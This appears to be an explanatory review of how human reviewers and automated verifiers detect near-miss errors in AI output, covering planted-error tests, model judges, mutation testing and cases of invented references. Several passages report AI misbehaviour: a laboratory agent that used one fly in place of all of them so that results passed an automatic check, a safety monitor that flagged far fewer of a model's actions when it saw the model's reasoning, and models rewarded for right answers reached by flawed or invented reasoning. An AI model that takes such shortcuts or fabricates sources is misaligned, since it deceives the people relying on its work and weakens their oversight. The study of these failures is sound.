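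In searches for a letter, feedback on planted errors has reduced misses with few extra false alarms, but these studies did not test it on near misses in AI text. In the chatbot experiments, people followed the chatbot only 21% of the time after four wrong answers in a row, although its next answer could be right. Reviewers who see mostly planted errors might likewise start rejecting correct work. To find out, a team would need to mix correct outputs with the planted errors, tell reviewers when they have wrongly rejected one, and record the rates of missed errors and wrong rejections.

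## Tests of automated verifiers

Researchers plant errors to test the programs that check AI output, as well as the people who check it. Most of these programs are answer matchers, software tests or model judges. An answer matcher compares the final answer with a stored one. A software test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A model judge is a language model that reads the output and classifies it as correct or incorrect, and may also criticise particular steps.

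Suppose a student simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes, which leaves 1/4. The method is invalid, but an answer matcher accepts the result because it checks only the final answer, which is right. If the student writes a program that crosses out shared digits, it passes a test with 16/64 but fails one with 12/24, where crossing out the twos gives 1/4 instead of 1/2. A model judge that sees the working may catch the error, but isn't guaranteed to. Algebraic checks and Lean do provide guarantees, but few outputs have the exact structure they need.

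### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Lucky answers like this 1/4 are fairly common in training. In *ContextRL*, Lu, Ma and colleagues (2026) counted them while training a small model, Qwen3-VL 8B, to answer questions about images and mathematical diagrams. Their judge, the larger Qwen3-VL 32B, had a full worked solution to each question. Of about 230,000 responses, 20,600 (8.9%) reached the right answer through reasoning that both this judge and an even larger model rejected. When people inspected 1,000 such responses, they found mistakes or invented details in 95.8%. In one case, the model correctly counted four horses in a photograph, but it had missed one horse and made up another.

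The judge accepted about 112,000 responses. If all of those also had the right final answer, about 15% of the answers that an answer matcher would have rewarded came from flawed reasoning.

Lu and colleagues then tested how much reference material a judge needs to catch these cases. Qwen3-VL 32B rejected 46% of them with no reference, 50% with the correct final answer, and 82% with the full solution. The final answer helped little because the responses agreed with it. The test favours the full solution, because the same judge had used it to select these responses. Still, a developer who has worked solutions will catch far fewer of these cases by giving the judge only the final answer.

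Rewarding such responses did modest harm in this study. When they made up 30% of a training set instead of none, the trained model's score fell from 63.1% to 61.3% on one mathematics benchmark and from 78.6% to 77.0% on another. Its score on a benchmark of high-resolution images hardly changed.

A judge can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) collected long answers in medicine, science, mathematics, programming and other subjects, with expert notes on what was wrong. They asked eight models whether each answer was flawed and, if so, where. GPT-4o did about as well as Claude Opus 4 at spotting flawed answers to graduate-level science questions but was worse at naming the flaw, a difference that scoring only the verdicts would miss.

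The hardest set contained 294 explanations that were right about whether a program worked but had faulty reasoning. The best model identified the actual problem in 40% of them, and human experts did so in 26%. The experts often disagreed, so some explanations may have more than one defensible criticism. The strongest models in the study, o3 and Claude Opus 4, date from 2025 and already outperformed people in some subjects. On medical questions, the best model identified the error in 80% of flawed answers, compared with 34% for a single clinician.

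### Errors in manuscripts

Model judges can do much worse on long documents, where an error may be one changed number among thousands of correct statements. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Each paper still contained evidence against the errors planted in it. In one example, the text gives a speed-up of 2.5-fold, but the results show 2.25-fold. A review counted as catching an error only if it identified where the error was and what was wrong.

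Two models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, caught 12.1% of the errors when Alharbi asked for an ordinary review. When he also told them to check numbers and claims against the tables and figures, they caught 22.2%. The table shows how much the results of ordinary reviews using only the text varied by type of error and model.

| Planted error | Pixtral-Large | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid statistical claim, such as a "significant" result with p = 0.08 | 67% | 28% |
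| Number that contradicts the results | 36% | 1% |
| Reversed trend, such as "degrades" for "improves" | 0% | 0% |

Anyone who knows the convention can see that a p-value of 0.08 shouldn't be called "significant", but readers have to check the data to notice a reversed trend. The models detected fewer errors overall when they were given the figures, and half of the text-only reviews described figures the models had never received.

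Both models are old, so their overall rates are weak evidence about current models. Pixtral-Large also proposed the errors and decided which reviews had caught them, although Alharbi agreed with 92% of the 63 decisions he rechecked. The study gives no false alarm rate, so the instruction to check may have made the models more careful, or only more likely to report errors, whether or not there were any.

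### Errors in proofs

Tests on mathematical proofs include newer models. Proofs suit this kind of test because, as *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) explains, one false claim can ruin an argument even if every later step follows correctly from it.

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, had experts mark natural errors in 888 proofs that models had written for university-level problems. Eleven models then judged the proofs. The table's middle column counts a flawed proof as caught only if the judge's explanation also agreed with the experts' account of the error.

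| Judge | Flawed proofs rejected | Rejected for the right reason | Valid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 73% | 55% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71% | 56% | 22% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65% | 51% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 49% | 39% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38% | 35% | 4% |

GPT-5.5 accepted fewer flawed proofs and rejected fewer valid ones than its predecessor GPT-5.2, so newer models can be better judges. But how well a model writes proofs doesn't reliably predict how well it checks them. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote better proofs than GPT-5.2 but caught far fewer flawed ones. It also rejected far fewer valid proofs, so part of the difference is how much evidence each model requires before it rejects a proof. When GPT-5.5 rejected valid proofs, it was nearly always too strict, for example about steps that mathematicians conventionally leave out.

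These rates probably understate how well the models would do on an ordinary batch of proofs. Kong and colleagues had a smaller model check each candidate proof several times and kept only those on which its verdicts varied, which removes the conspicuous errors and leaves the near misses.

GPT-5.5 accepted 112 flawed proofs. The experts had found a reasoning error, such as an unjustified leap or a false claim, in 74 of them and a structural error, such as an incomplete argument, in 25. Reasoning errors may be the larger group because they are harder to detect or simply because they are more common. Telling which requires a detection rate for each type, and calculating that rate also requires the number of errors of that type that GPT-5.5 caught.

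Grading a proof is harder than accepting or rejecting it. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in solutions to the six problems of the 2025 US mathematical olympiad and had experts grade the 48 resulting solutions from 0 to 7. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, with larger differences between grades lowering the score more. Two experts reached 0.76. With standard grading methods, no model reached 0.70, even when given a correct solution and the marking scheme. The best score without the solution and scheme was 0.53. Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Kimi K2.5 graded too generously, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash graded too harshly.

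Automated verifiers also have difficulty checking individual steps. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) describes an earlier test, Hard2Verify, in which people labelled each step of long mathematical solutions. It included process reward models, which are trained to score single steps. The strongest of these scored between 0.35 and 0.60 on a measure that is high only when a model does well on both correct and incorrect steps.

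By contrast, *LemmaBench* (2026) reports that mathematicians found its judge reliable when they checked its verdicts on proofs of research-level lemmas (small results that support larger ones). The paper's rationale is that evaluating a proof is usually easier for a model than producing one. Both findings could hold, because a judge can agree with mathematicians on most proofs and still fail on proofs selected for being hard to judge. The selected proofs are the more relevant test for near-miss errors.

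### Planted errors and natural ones

Developers can also train a checker on planted errors, but it may learn the habits of whoever planted them. In *INVAR-Agri*, Oksanen (2026) trained a small model, EuroLLM-1.7B, to compare English manuals for farm machinery with translations into 24 languages. He tested it on 5,332 planted errors. Some changed words, such as "must" to "should" or "switch off" to "switch on", and others changed numbers and units.

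Before training, the model flagged 19% of the planted errors and 19% of the unmodified passages, which is no better than guessing. After training, it caught 93% to 98% of the errors in each word-level category and flagged only 3% of unmodified passages. It caught 85% of the changed numbers and 62% of the changed units.

The checker's weak spots came from differences between the training errors and the test errors. For training, Oksanen had doubled numbers, halved them or multiplied them by 1.5. In the test, the checker caught most numbers that were ten times too large, but only 4% to 55% of those that were ten times too small, depending on the training run. It missed every case in which "Nm", the unit for bolt torque, became "N". These failures show that the checker had not learned a general ability to compare numbers and units.

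The trained checker also raised false alarms on real text. It flagged 20 of 500 unmodified Finnish passages, but when Oksanen read those 20, only one differed in meaning from the English. Ten of the false alarms came from "tulee", a normal Finnish way to express an obligation, which the checker took for a weak "should". The other nine came from sentences that expressed a prohibition without a negative word. So 95% of the alerts were wrong, although the checker had detected more than 90% of planted errors. That detection rate could still be accurate. If only one of the 500 passages contained an error, a checker that caught it and wrongly flagged 19 others would produce the same result.

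Oksanen also tested back-translation, in which a model translates the foreign text back into English so that someone can compare it with the English original. Training the model on the manufacturer's own manuals raised its standard scores for translation quality but reduced the share of weakened obligations that remained visible in the back-translation from 94% to 30%. In one Estonian sentence, he had changed "must" to "should", and the trained model translated it back as "must". The model had learned the usual wording of such manuals and restored it, much as readers mentally fill in a missing word without noticing that it is missing.

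The method of planting errors also affects how hard they are to find. Ospanov and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.6 plant errors in proofs, and the models' grades matched the intended grades more closely on these proofs than on the hand-made set. Oksanen used an automatic filter to discard doubtful planted errors, but 26 of the 30 rejected Finnish errors he checked were valid. The filter was more likely to keep short changes in one place, so errors that affect several parts of a sentence were scarcer in the test than they might be in practice.

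Testing on natural errors avoids these problems but creates others. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026) studies verifiers that review an AI agent's planned steps before the agent carries them out. In a test on 31 natural errors, a verifier caught 9.7 percentage points more of them when it reviewed three steps at once instead of one, but the confidence interval ran from 3.2 points fewer to 25.8 points more, so the result is inconclusive. The researchers tried to collect more cases from existing records, but each step in those records depended on the result of the one before. When they presented several steps as not yet carried out, the verifier usually replied that it couldn't judge the later ones.

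### Software tests as spot checks

A program's tests are a spot check of its behaviour, since they cover a few of its possible inputs. For example, the discount function that wrongly leaves out orders of exactly $100 fails for only one of the 100,000 possible order values up to $1,000, counted in whole cents. A hundred tests with random amounts would have a 0.1% chance of finding the error, but a single test with exactly $100 would find it. The choice of tests therefore matters more than their number.

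SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, gives models real bug reports from open-source projects and runs the projects' tests on the models' patches (changes to the code). *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites two earlier efforts to recheck such results. In one, researchers examined 251 patches from a GPT-4-based system and judged 12.75% to be wrong despite passing the tests. In the other, an average of 7.8% of the passing patches from three systems were wrong.

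Stronger tests raise these figures. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a two-stage method for strengthening tests. The first stage adds tests for code that the patch affects but no existing test runs. In the second, a model writes plausible wrong patches that pass the existing tests, and the system creates tests to reject them. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed, or 20%.

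Some of those patches may be correct, because a test can be too strict. Before the main count, the SWE-ABS team inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 with new tests that depended on how one particular correct patch behaved, so a different correct patch could have failed them. The team revised or removed those tests, but others like them may remain.

Some of the original tests also demand more than the bug report asks for. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) reports a search that flagged such tests in 13% of the tasks that a programmer could complete within 15 minutes and 58% of those that would take more than an hour. Among the longer tasks, the top 30 systems solved an average of 16% of the flagged ones and 68% of the others. Some of the failures on hard tasks may therefore be correct patches that the tests rejected.

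A test suite, like any verifier, needs to be measured on both its detection rate and its false alarm rate. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) proposes a strict way to combine the two, in which a suite gets credit for a task only if it reproduces the original bug, rejects every wrong patch in a prepared set and accepts every correct one. A suite that rejects every patch would therefore score zero.

### Mutation testing

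Programmers have planted errors to evaluate tests since the 1970s. In mutation testing, a tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small change, and runs the tests on every copy. For the discount function, it might replace "at least $100" with "more than $100". If the tests use only orders of $50 and $200, both versions pass, so the programmer needs to add a test at $100. The share of changed copies that fail at least one test is the mutation score. A perfect score may be impossible, because some changes don't affect what the program does.

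Real bugs are often larger than one changed symbol. Mutation testing relies on the assumption that tests good enough to catch small faults will also catch most complex ones. Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Frederick Sayward called this the coupling effect in 1978. Jeff Offutt tested it in 1992 by combining small faults in short programs, and found that tests designed to catch the single faults caught nearly all the combinations. This supports the assumption only for complex faults that consist of several simple ones, and a programmer who misunderstands the task can introduce a fault that doesn't.

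In a 2014 study, *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, René Just and colleagues examined 357 real bugs from five open-source programs. For 73% of them, tests that caught the bug also caught small planted faults that otherwise similar tests missed. For another 10%, establishing this link would have required new or stronger kinds of planted fault. The remaining 17% had no such link, often because the repair required a different algorithm. A high mutation score, the share of planted faults that tests catch, is therefore good evidence that tests catch slips, but weaker evidence that they catch a wrong approach.

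The wrong patches in SWE-ABS partly address this weakness, because a model writes them to look like reasonable solutions. However, they cover only the mistakes that this model generates.

### Judges that trust an account of the work

A judge often receives an account of the work, such as a tool's report or the author's reasoning, along with the work itself. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested what happens when that account is false. They asked eleven model configurations from four developers to look for security holes in short pieces of C and C++ code, accompanied by notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. The code consisted of 916 pairs of functions, each with a vulnerable version and a repaired one.

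Some of the notes were fabricated. They gave either a false assurance that the vulnerable version contained the safety check it lacked, or a false alarm that the repaired version lacked a check it had. The models could have disproved either claim by reading the code.

False assurances lowered the detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy. The models tended to look for and find a check when a note said it was missing, but they more often believed a note that said a check was present. True notes raised accuracy by only about two points.

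A checklist can narrow a judge's attention to the items on it. In an early trial with 30 pairs, one model judged 10 correctly without notes, but only 5 or 6 when Liu and Gao gave it the analyser's findings as a checklist, because it tended to declare the code safe once it had worked through the list.

Telling the models to treat assurances as unproven claims seemed to help at first, but the benefit disappeared on new examples. It worked better to check each note against the code in a separate step and then show the model which notes were false. In a test planned in advance, this raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points. For a second model, the gain was about half as large and not statistically reliable.

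Anthropic found a similar weakness in one of its monitors. The monitor flagged about 1% of Claude Mythos 5's actions in a real security incident when it had access to the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it did not.

### Error types and shared blind spots

Oksanen's checker caught 91% of all planted errors but missed every error involving "Nm". A team can find such gaps, which an average hides, by measuring each type of error separately. The test should also include correct outputs with harmless changes, such as a decimal comma in place of a point, and some types of error that the developers didn't use in training. The checker should also have to name the error, since it may reach the right verdict by luck.

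A test needs a fair number of planted errors of each type. If a verifier catches all 20 errors of one type, its true detection rate for that type could still be as low as 86%, and if it misses all 20, the rate could be as high as 14%.

Running a judge several times changes its results less than it would if the passes were independent. Kong and colleagues trained a judge and accepted a proof only if eight separate passes all accepted it. This raised the judge's detection rate on 94 proofs from 77% to 85% and its false alarm rate from 19% to 21%. The passes mostly repeated each other's verdicts, whether right or wrong. If each pass had an independent 23% chance of missing a flawed proof, all eight would miss the same one less than once in 100,000 times, rather than 15% of the time. Independent passes would also have raised the false alarm rate to about 81%.

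Judges from different developers differ more. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* reports that the errors of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. This low overlap is a good reason to combine judges, but it doesn't show that their errors are independent. If two judges each got a random 10% of cases wrong, both would be wrong in 1% of cases and at least one in 19%, an overlap of about 5%. Whether 16% is more than chance depends on how often the judges err. A team can measure shared misses directly by giving all its judges the same planted errors and counting how many of each type they all miss.

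When judges miss the same errors, a different kind of check may help more than another model. Oksanen wrote a simple rule that compared the numbers and units in the two texts. It caught every planted change to a number or unit, including all the cases of "Nm" that the trained checker missed. Together, the rule and the checker caught 97% of the planted errors other than removed conditions. But they also flagged 39% of the harmless edits, because the rule treated a different way of writing thousands as a different number.

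## Near-miss errors found in everyday use

Unlike researchers who plant errors, people doing ordinary work don't know where to look for them. A useful account of a case therefore describes what looked right, what was wrong and how somebody noticed. Two of the clearest cases are older than language models.

### Two machines that got digits wrong

In 2013 the German computer scientist David Kriesel reported that a Xerox office machine had changed the numbers on a scanned building plan. The plan gave the areas of three rooms as 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but in the copy all three were 14.13. The wrong digits were sharp and in the right place. They stood out only because a large room now had the same area as a much smaller one.

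The cause was a compression method that divides a page into small patches, stores only one of any patches that look alike, and reuses it. When the software matched two patches that were different, the copy showed a wrong number. Kriesel then scanned columns of figures, compared them with the originals and found 6s that had become 8s. A bad copy is usually blurred, which warns the reader, but these wrong numbers were printed clearly.

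Intel's Pentium processor made division errors on rare inputs. In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician in Virginia, was adding up reciprocals of prime numbers on several computers, and the results from one with the new processor disagreed with the rest. He took about four months to rule out other causes. Five entries were wrong in the lookup table the processor used for division. For 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727, it gave 1.33373907 instead of 1.33382045, so the first four digits were right.

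Intel estimated that one random division in nine billion would give a wrong answer. A tester would therefore need to try about 27 billion random divisions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. Multiplying the quotient by the divisor is a much better check. In this case, the result is 256 less than 4,195,835, which exposes the error without a second computer.

### Invented references and altered ones

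False references are among the best-documented errors in AI-assisted writing, because anyone can look a reference up. In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues list 100 false references from 53 papers at a leading AI conference. A tool that GPTZero sells flagged them by searching for each reference online, and people then confirmed the results. At least three reviewers had already evaluated each paper.

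Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted the 100 references by hand. The table shows the three largest groups.

| Kind | Number | What looked right | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly invented | 66 | Format, topic, often a real journal or conference | No such work exists |
| Partly altered | 27 | Some details of a real paper | Other details, such as authors or title |
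| Real identifier, wrong paper | 4 | A link that works | The link leads to a different paper |

A title search usually exposes a wholly invented reference, but it can seem to confirm a real one with altered details. One paper cited a real study, MuSR, but left out two of its authors, listed someone who wasn't an author, and named the wrong conference. A reader who searched for the title would find the study and probably stop checking.

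Some of the 100 were not near misses. Two gave the author as "Firstname Lastname", and another credited "John Smith and Jane Doe". Anyone who read those lines would have noticed, so the reviewers probably never looked at them. Surviving peer review is therefore weak evidence that an error was hard to see.

The origin of a false reference can also be hard to establish. Ansari found the same false reference in a NeurIPS paper and an earlier paper, and suggests that a language model had learned it from its training data. But the two papers share the unusual name NFL-BA and nearly the same subject, so they look like two versions of one paper. If so, the writers may have kept their old reference list.

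*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) found 13 false references among the 9,012 in 50 surveys of language-model research. Nine of them recombined parts of real publications. One used the real name of a method, REPE, and an identifier in a real conference's format, but had the wrong authors, title and conference. Two others carried the correct identifier of the work they distorted, so a reader who followed the link would reach a real and relevant paper.

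Automatic comparison of author lists flagged only two of the nine. The comparison works only if the title search finds the real paper, and altered titles often prevented this. İlter had to read the doubtful entries to identify the rest.

İlter found mostly recombined references, while Ansari found mostly invented ones. The difference is partly one of classification, because Ansari counted some references as wholly invented even though they named a real journal. The distinction still matters for checking, because searching for the work is enough to expose an invented reference, but finding the error in an altered one requires comparing every field.

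Eleven of İlter's 13 false references were in two papers. The paper with the most had 7 among its 336 references. A reviewer who looked up 20 of the 336 at random would have had about a 35% chance of picking at least one false one. Finding one false reference is a good reason to check the whole list.

### Consultancy reports

In October 2025 the consulting firm KPMG published a report on how companies use AI agents to serve customers. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* tabulates the report's 45 references. Five were accurate, 28 were altered versions of real sources, and 12 were too vague to trace. The altered ones usually named the right company, but most had a paraphrased title, and some gave the subject of an article as its author.

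The investigators also compared the 33 traceable references with the claims they were meant to support. By their labels, only one of the five accurate references fully supported its claim, compared with 11 of the 28 altered ones. The sample is small, but it shows that confirming a reference exists does not establish that it supports the text.

One claim about AI agents cited an article in which the "agents" were human, so a keyword search would not have caught the error. Another cited a 2019 press release from a Japanese railway that didn't mention AI. The date alone should have raised doubts, since companies could not buy AI agents of this kind in 2019.

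GPTZero has a commercial interest in such findings, but Engadget's *A report on the benefits of AI* reports that the Financial Times also verified them. KPMG withdrew its report, according to Tech Edition's *KPMG withdraws AI report after investigation uncovers widespread inaccuracies*. GPTZero infers from the pattern of errors that an AI tool wrote the references, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

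In 2025 Christopher Rudge, a legal academic in Sydney, spotted a false reference in a report that Deloitte had written for the Australian government. It credited a colleague of his with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. The colleague was real and the reference looked normal, so a reader who didn't know her work would have had to look the book up to catch the error. The report also contained other false references and an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte refunded part of its fee, A$98,000 according to Ansari.

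### Altered quotations

A quotation can be wrong even when the speaker and tone are right. In research published in February 2025, BBC journalists reviewed four AI assistants' answers to 100 questions about the news. About one in eight of the quotations the assistants attributed to BBC articles was altered or absent from the article.

The journalists could compare each quotation with the article, which few readers of an AI answer will do. A program can also compare them, but an exact search treats a changed comma and a missing "not" alike, so a person still has to judge the mismatches. The BBC's figure combines altered quotations with invented ones, so it doesn't show how many were close to the original. The assistants are now old, so the rate is probably out of date.

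### Why collections of cases cannot give a rate

All these cases became public because somebody caught the error. The AI Incident Database's entry on KPMG's report, *Incident 1563* (2026), is dated June 30, 2026, shortly after GPTZero published its investigation. By then the errors had been public for about eight months without appearing in the database. Errors that nobody has noticed are also missing from it, and nobody knows how many there are.

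A collection can also misrepresent which errors are common. Ansari's table contains 66 invented references and 27 altered ones. If the search had caught, hypothetically, 90% of invented references but only 30% of altered ones, the true totals would be about 73 and 90, and altered references would be the larger group. GPTZero says its tool catches 99 of 100 flawed references, but it published only confirmed cases and excludes errors that a person might plausibly have made, which probably removes more altered references than invented ones.

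Scans of a whole set of papers are better evidence because they show what share of the papers contain errors. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined every paper from three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 cited at least one work that doesn't exist, and most of those papers were from 2025. Extra searching in 2025 can't explain the rise, because the study covered both years in full.

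Scans of similar papers have produced different rates. GPTZero's 53 papers are about 1% of those it scanned, while *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) found at least two likely false references in roughly 5% of the 2025 papers at NeurIPS and a security conference. GPTZero's count is a minimum because it includes only false references that people had confirmed. The higher figure comes from an automated system and may include false alarms.

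False alarms can outnumber real errors in such a scan. In the first version of the study, İlter reported that 17% of references could not be traced. Most of those failures came from the checking program, which garbled references while extracting them from PDF files. In the second version, İlter confirmed 652 of the 939 references first classified as phantoms as real works, and none as false. That version found 13 false references, or 0.14%.

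*Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of papers on computing education, started with 464 suspicious references and confirmed 30 after manual checking. Rejecting papers based on unchecked flags would punish many careful writers. The ICLR conference screened its 2026 submissions automatically and reported a significant rate of false alarms, according to *HALLMARK* (2026). The conference rejected only papers with confirmed cases.

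The rate also depends on where the papers come from. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) cites estimates for 2025 that range from 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, a server for biology preprints, to 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts mainly social science.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions, and 85.3% of the false references were still there. Writers, reviewers and editors together had removed about 15% before publication. The true share removed could be somewhat higher, because some references counted as false may be real works that are missing from the databases, and these would rightly stay in the paper.

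### Who catches what in ordinary work

Complete records of a team's work can show which errors were found and who found them. Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, kept every message from three experiments on nanoparticle films. One scientist directed a lead agent and several specialist agents, which controlled the instrument, analysed the data and chose where to measure next. A separate AI audit then traced who had made, caught and fixed each error.

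The table shows how many of the agents' known errors the human caught.

| Errors made by | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead agent | 12 of 53 (23%) | 4 of 73 (5%) | 11 of 64 (17%) |
| Specialist agents | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 8 of 64 (12.5%) | 15 of 57 (26%) |
| All agents | 15 of 77 (19%) | 12 of 137 (9%) | 26 of 121 (21%) |

The agents caught the rest of the errors, often their own. They also caught 19 of the 21 errors that the human made, such as a value that was wrong by a factor of ten. The totals include only errors that somebody caught, so these percentages are not detection rates. The errors also vary in importance, and about a third or more of the corrections in each experiment only fixed a mistaken statement.

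Agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs, while the human scientist caught errors by asking whether the results made physical sense. In the third experiment, the scientist wanted the instrument to be able to move in steps as small as 0.01 mm, and the lead agent confirmed the setting. But the scientist saw on a plot that the measured positions still lay on a 0.05 mm grid. The setting was correct but had no effect, so checking it again would not have helped. An agent then found and fixed the fault in the code.

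*The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh from the research institute Data & Society, describes a case from another laboratory, where an agent had to measure how fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the flies. Instead it used one fly to represent all of them. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the results fell within the allowed tolerance and an automatic check would have accepted them.

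The team found the shortcut only when it reviewed how the agent had reached its numbers. With different flies, the same procedure could have given a badly wrong answer. Repeating the analysis on data where one fly behaves unusually would also expose the shortcut, without anyone reading the agent's records.

The lead researcher also described an error that leaves the plots looking normal. Some programming languages number the first item 0 and others number it 1. If an agent moves data between them without adjusting, every label shifts by one video frame. As a quick check, the lab plots the movement of a fly's left and right legs, which should alternate. The legs still alternate after a shift of one frame, so this check would miss the error. Comparing a few labels with their video frames would be more reliable.

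Reviewing an agent's procedure can take more reading than most people will do to check one answer. In a study that Passi and Singh cite, five agents exchanged 7,230 words of messages while answering a question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

Interviews help explain why people check less over time. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 12 regular AI users about times they had accepted its output without careful evaluation. Some thought the task wasn't worth the effort, or were in a hurry. One checked the AI's work at first but stopped after it kept doing well. Another tried a few functions of a program but never read the code.

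Some people realised only later that they had stopped checking. One became more careful after an AI cited an article that didn't exist, but near-miss errors are rarely obvious enough to have that effect. Twelve people's accounts of their own lapses can't show how common such lapses are. In the follow-up experiment, though, 36 programmers missed most of the hidden defects and were usually confident in the faulty programs.

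### More code without more reversals

In a study of 802 developers by He and colleagues, the share of code changes that the company later reverted (undid) did not rise as the number of completed changes per developer doubled. This is evidence that, despite the cases above, faster AI-assisted work does not have to be full of hidden errors.

This is good evidence against a large increase in the rate of conspicuous errors. If many more changes had crashed programs or broken features that people use every day, colleagues would probably have undone a larger share of them. The study also covers months of real work at a company, so it is more relevant to everyday use than a list of embarrassing cases. But the number of changes doubled while the share undone stayed stable, so the number of reversals also about doubled.

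Reversals are much weaker evidence about near misses. Developers revert a change only after someone notices a problem, traces it to that change, and decides to undo the change rather than fix it. Suppose 5% of a company's changes contain a serious error, people later notice 40% of those errors, and developers revert half of the changes with a noticed error. The company then reverts 1% of its changes. If the error rate doubles to 10% but people notice only 20% of the errors, the company still reverts 1%.

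In that example, the unnoticed errors rise from 3 in every 100 changes to 8. Since developers also make twice as many changes, the total number of unnoticed errors grows more than fivefold, while the share of reversals stays the same. The reversal data don't show that this happened, but they don't rule it out. A lack of failed tests would not rule it out either, because patches can pass a project's tests and still be wrong.

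A change made last week has had less time to cause trouble than one made last year, so a fair comparison counts reverts over the same length of time after each change. Errors that occur only in rare conditions may take longer to appear than any practical follow-up period. To estimate how common those are, the company would have to randomly sample unreverted changes from before and after the increase and have people test them against their original requirements without knowing which period each came from.
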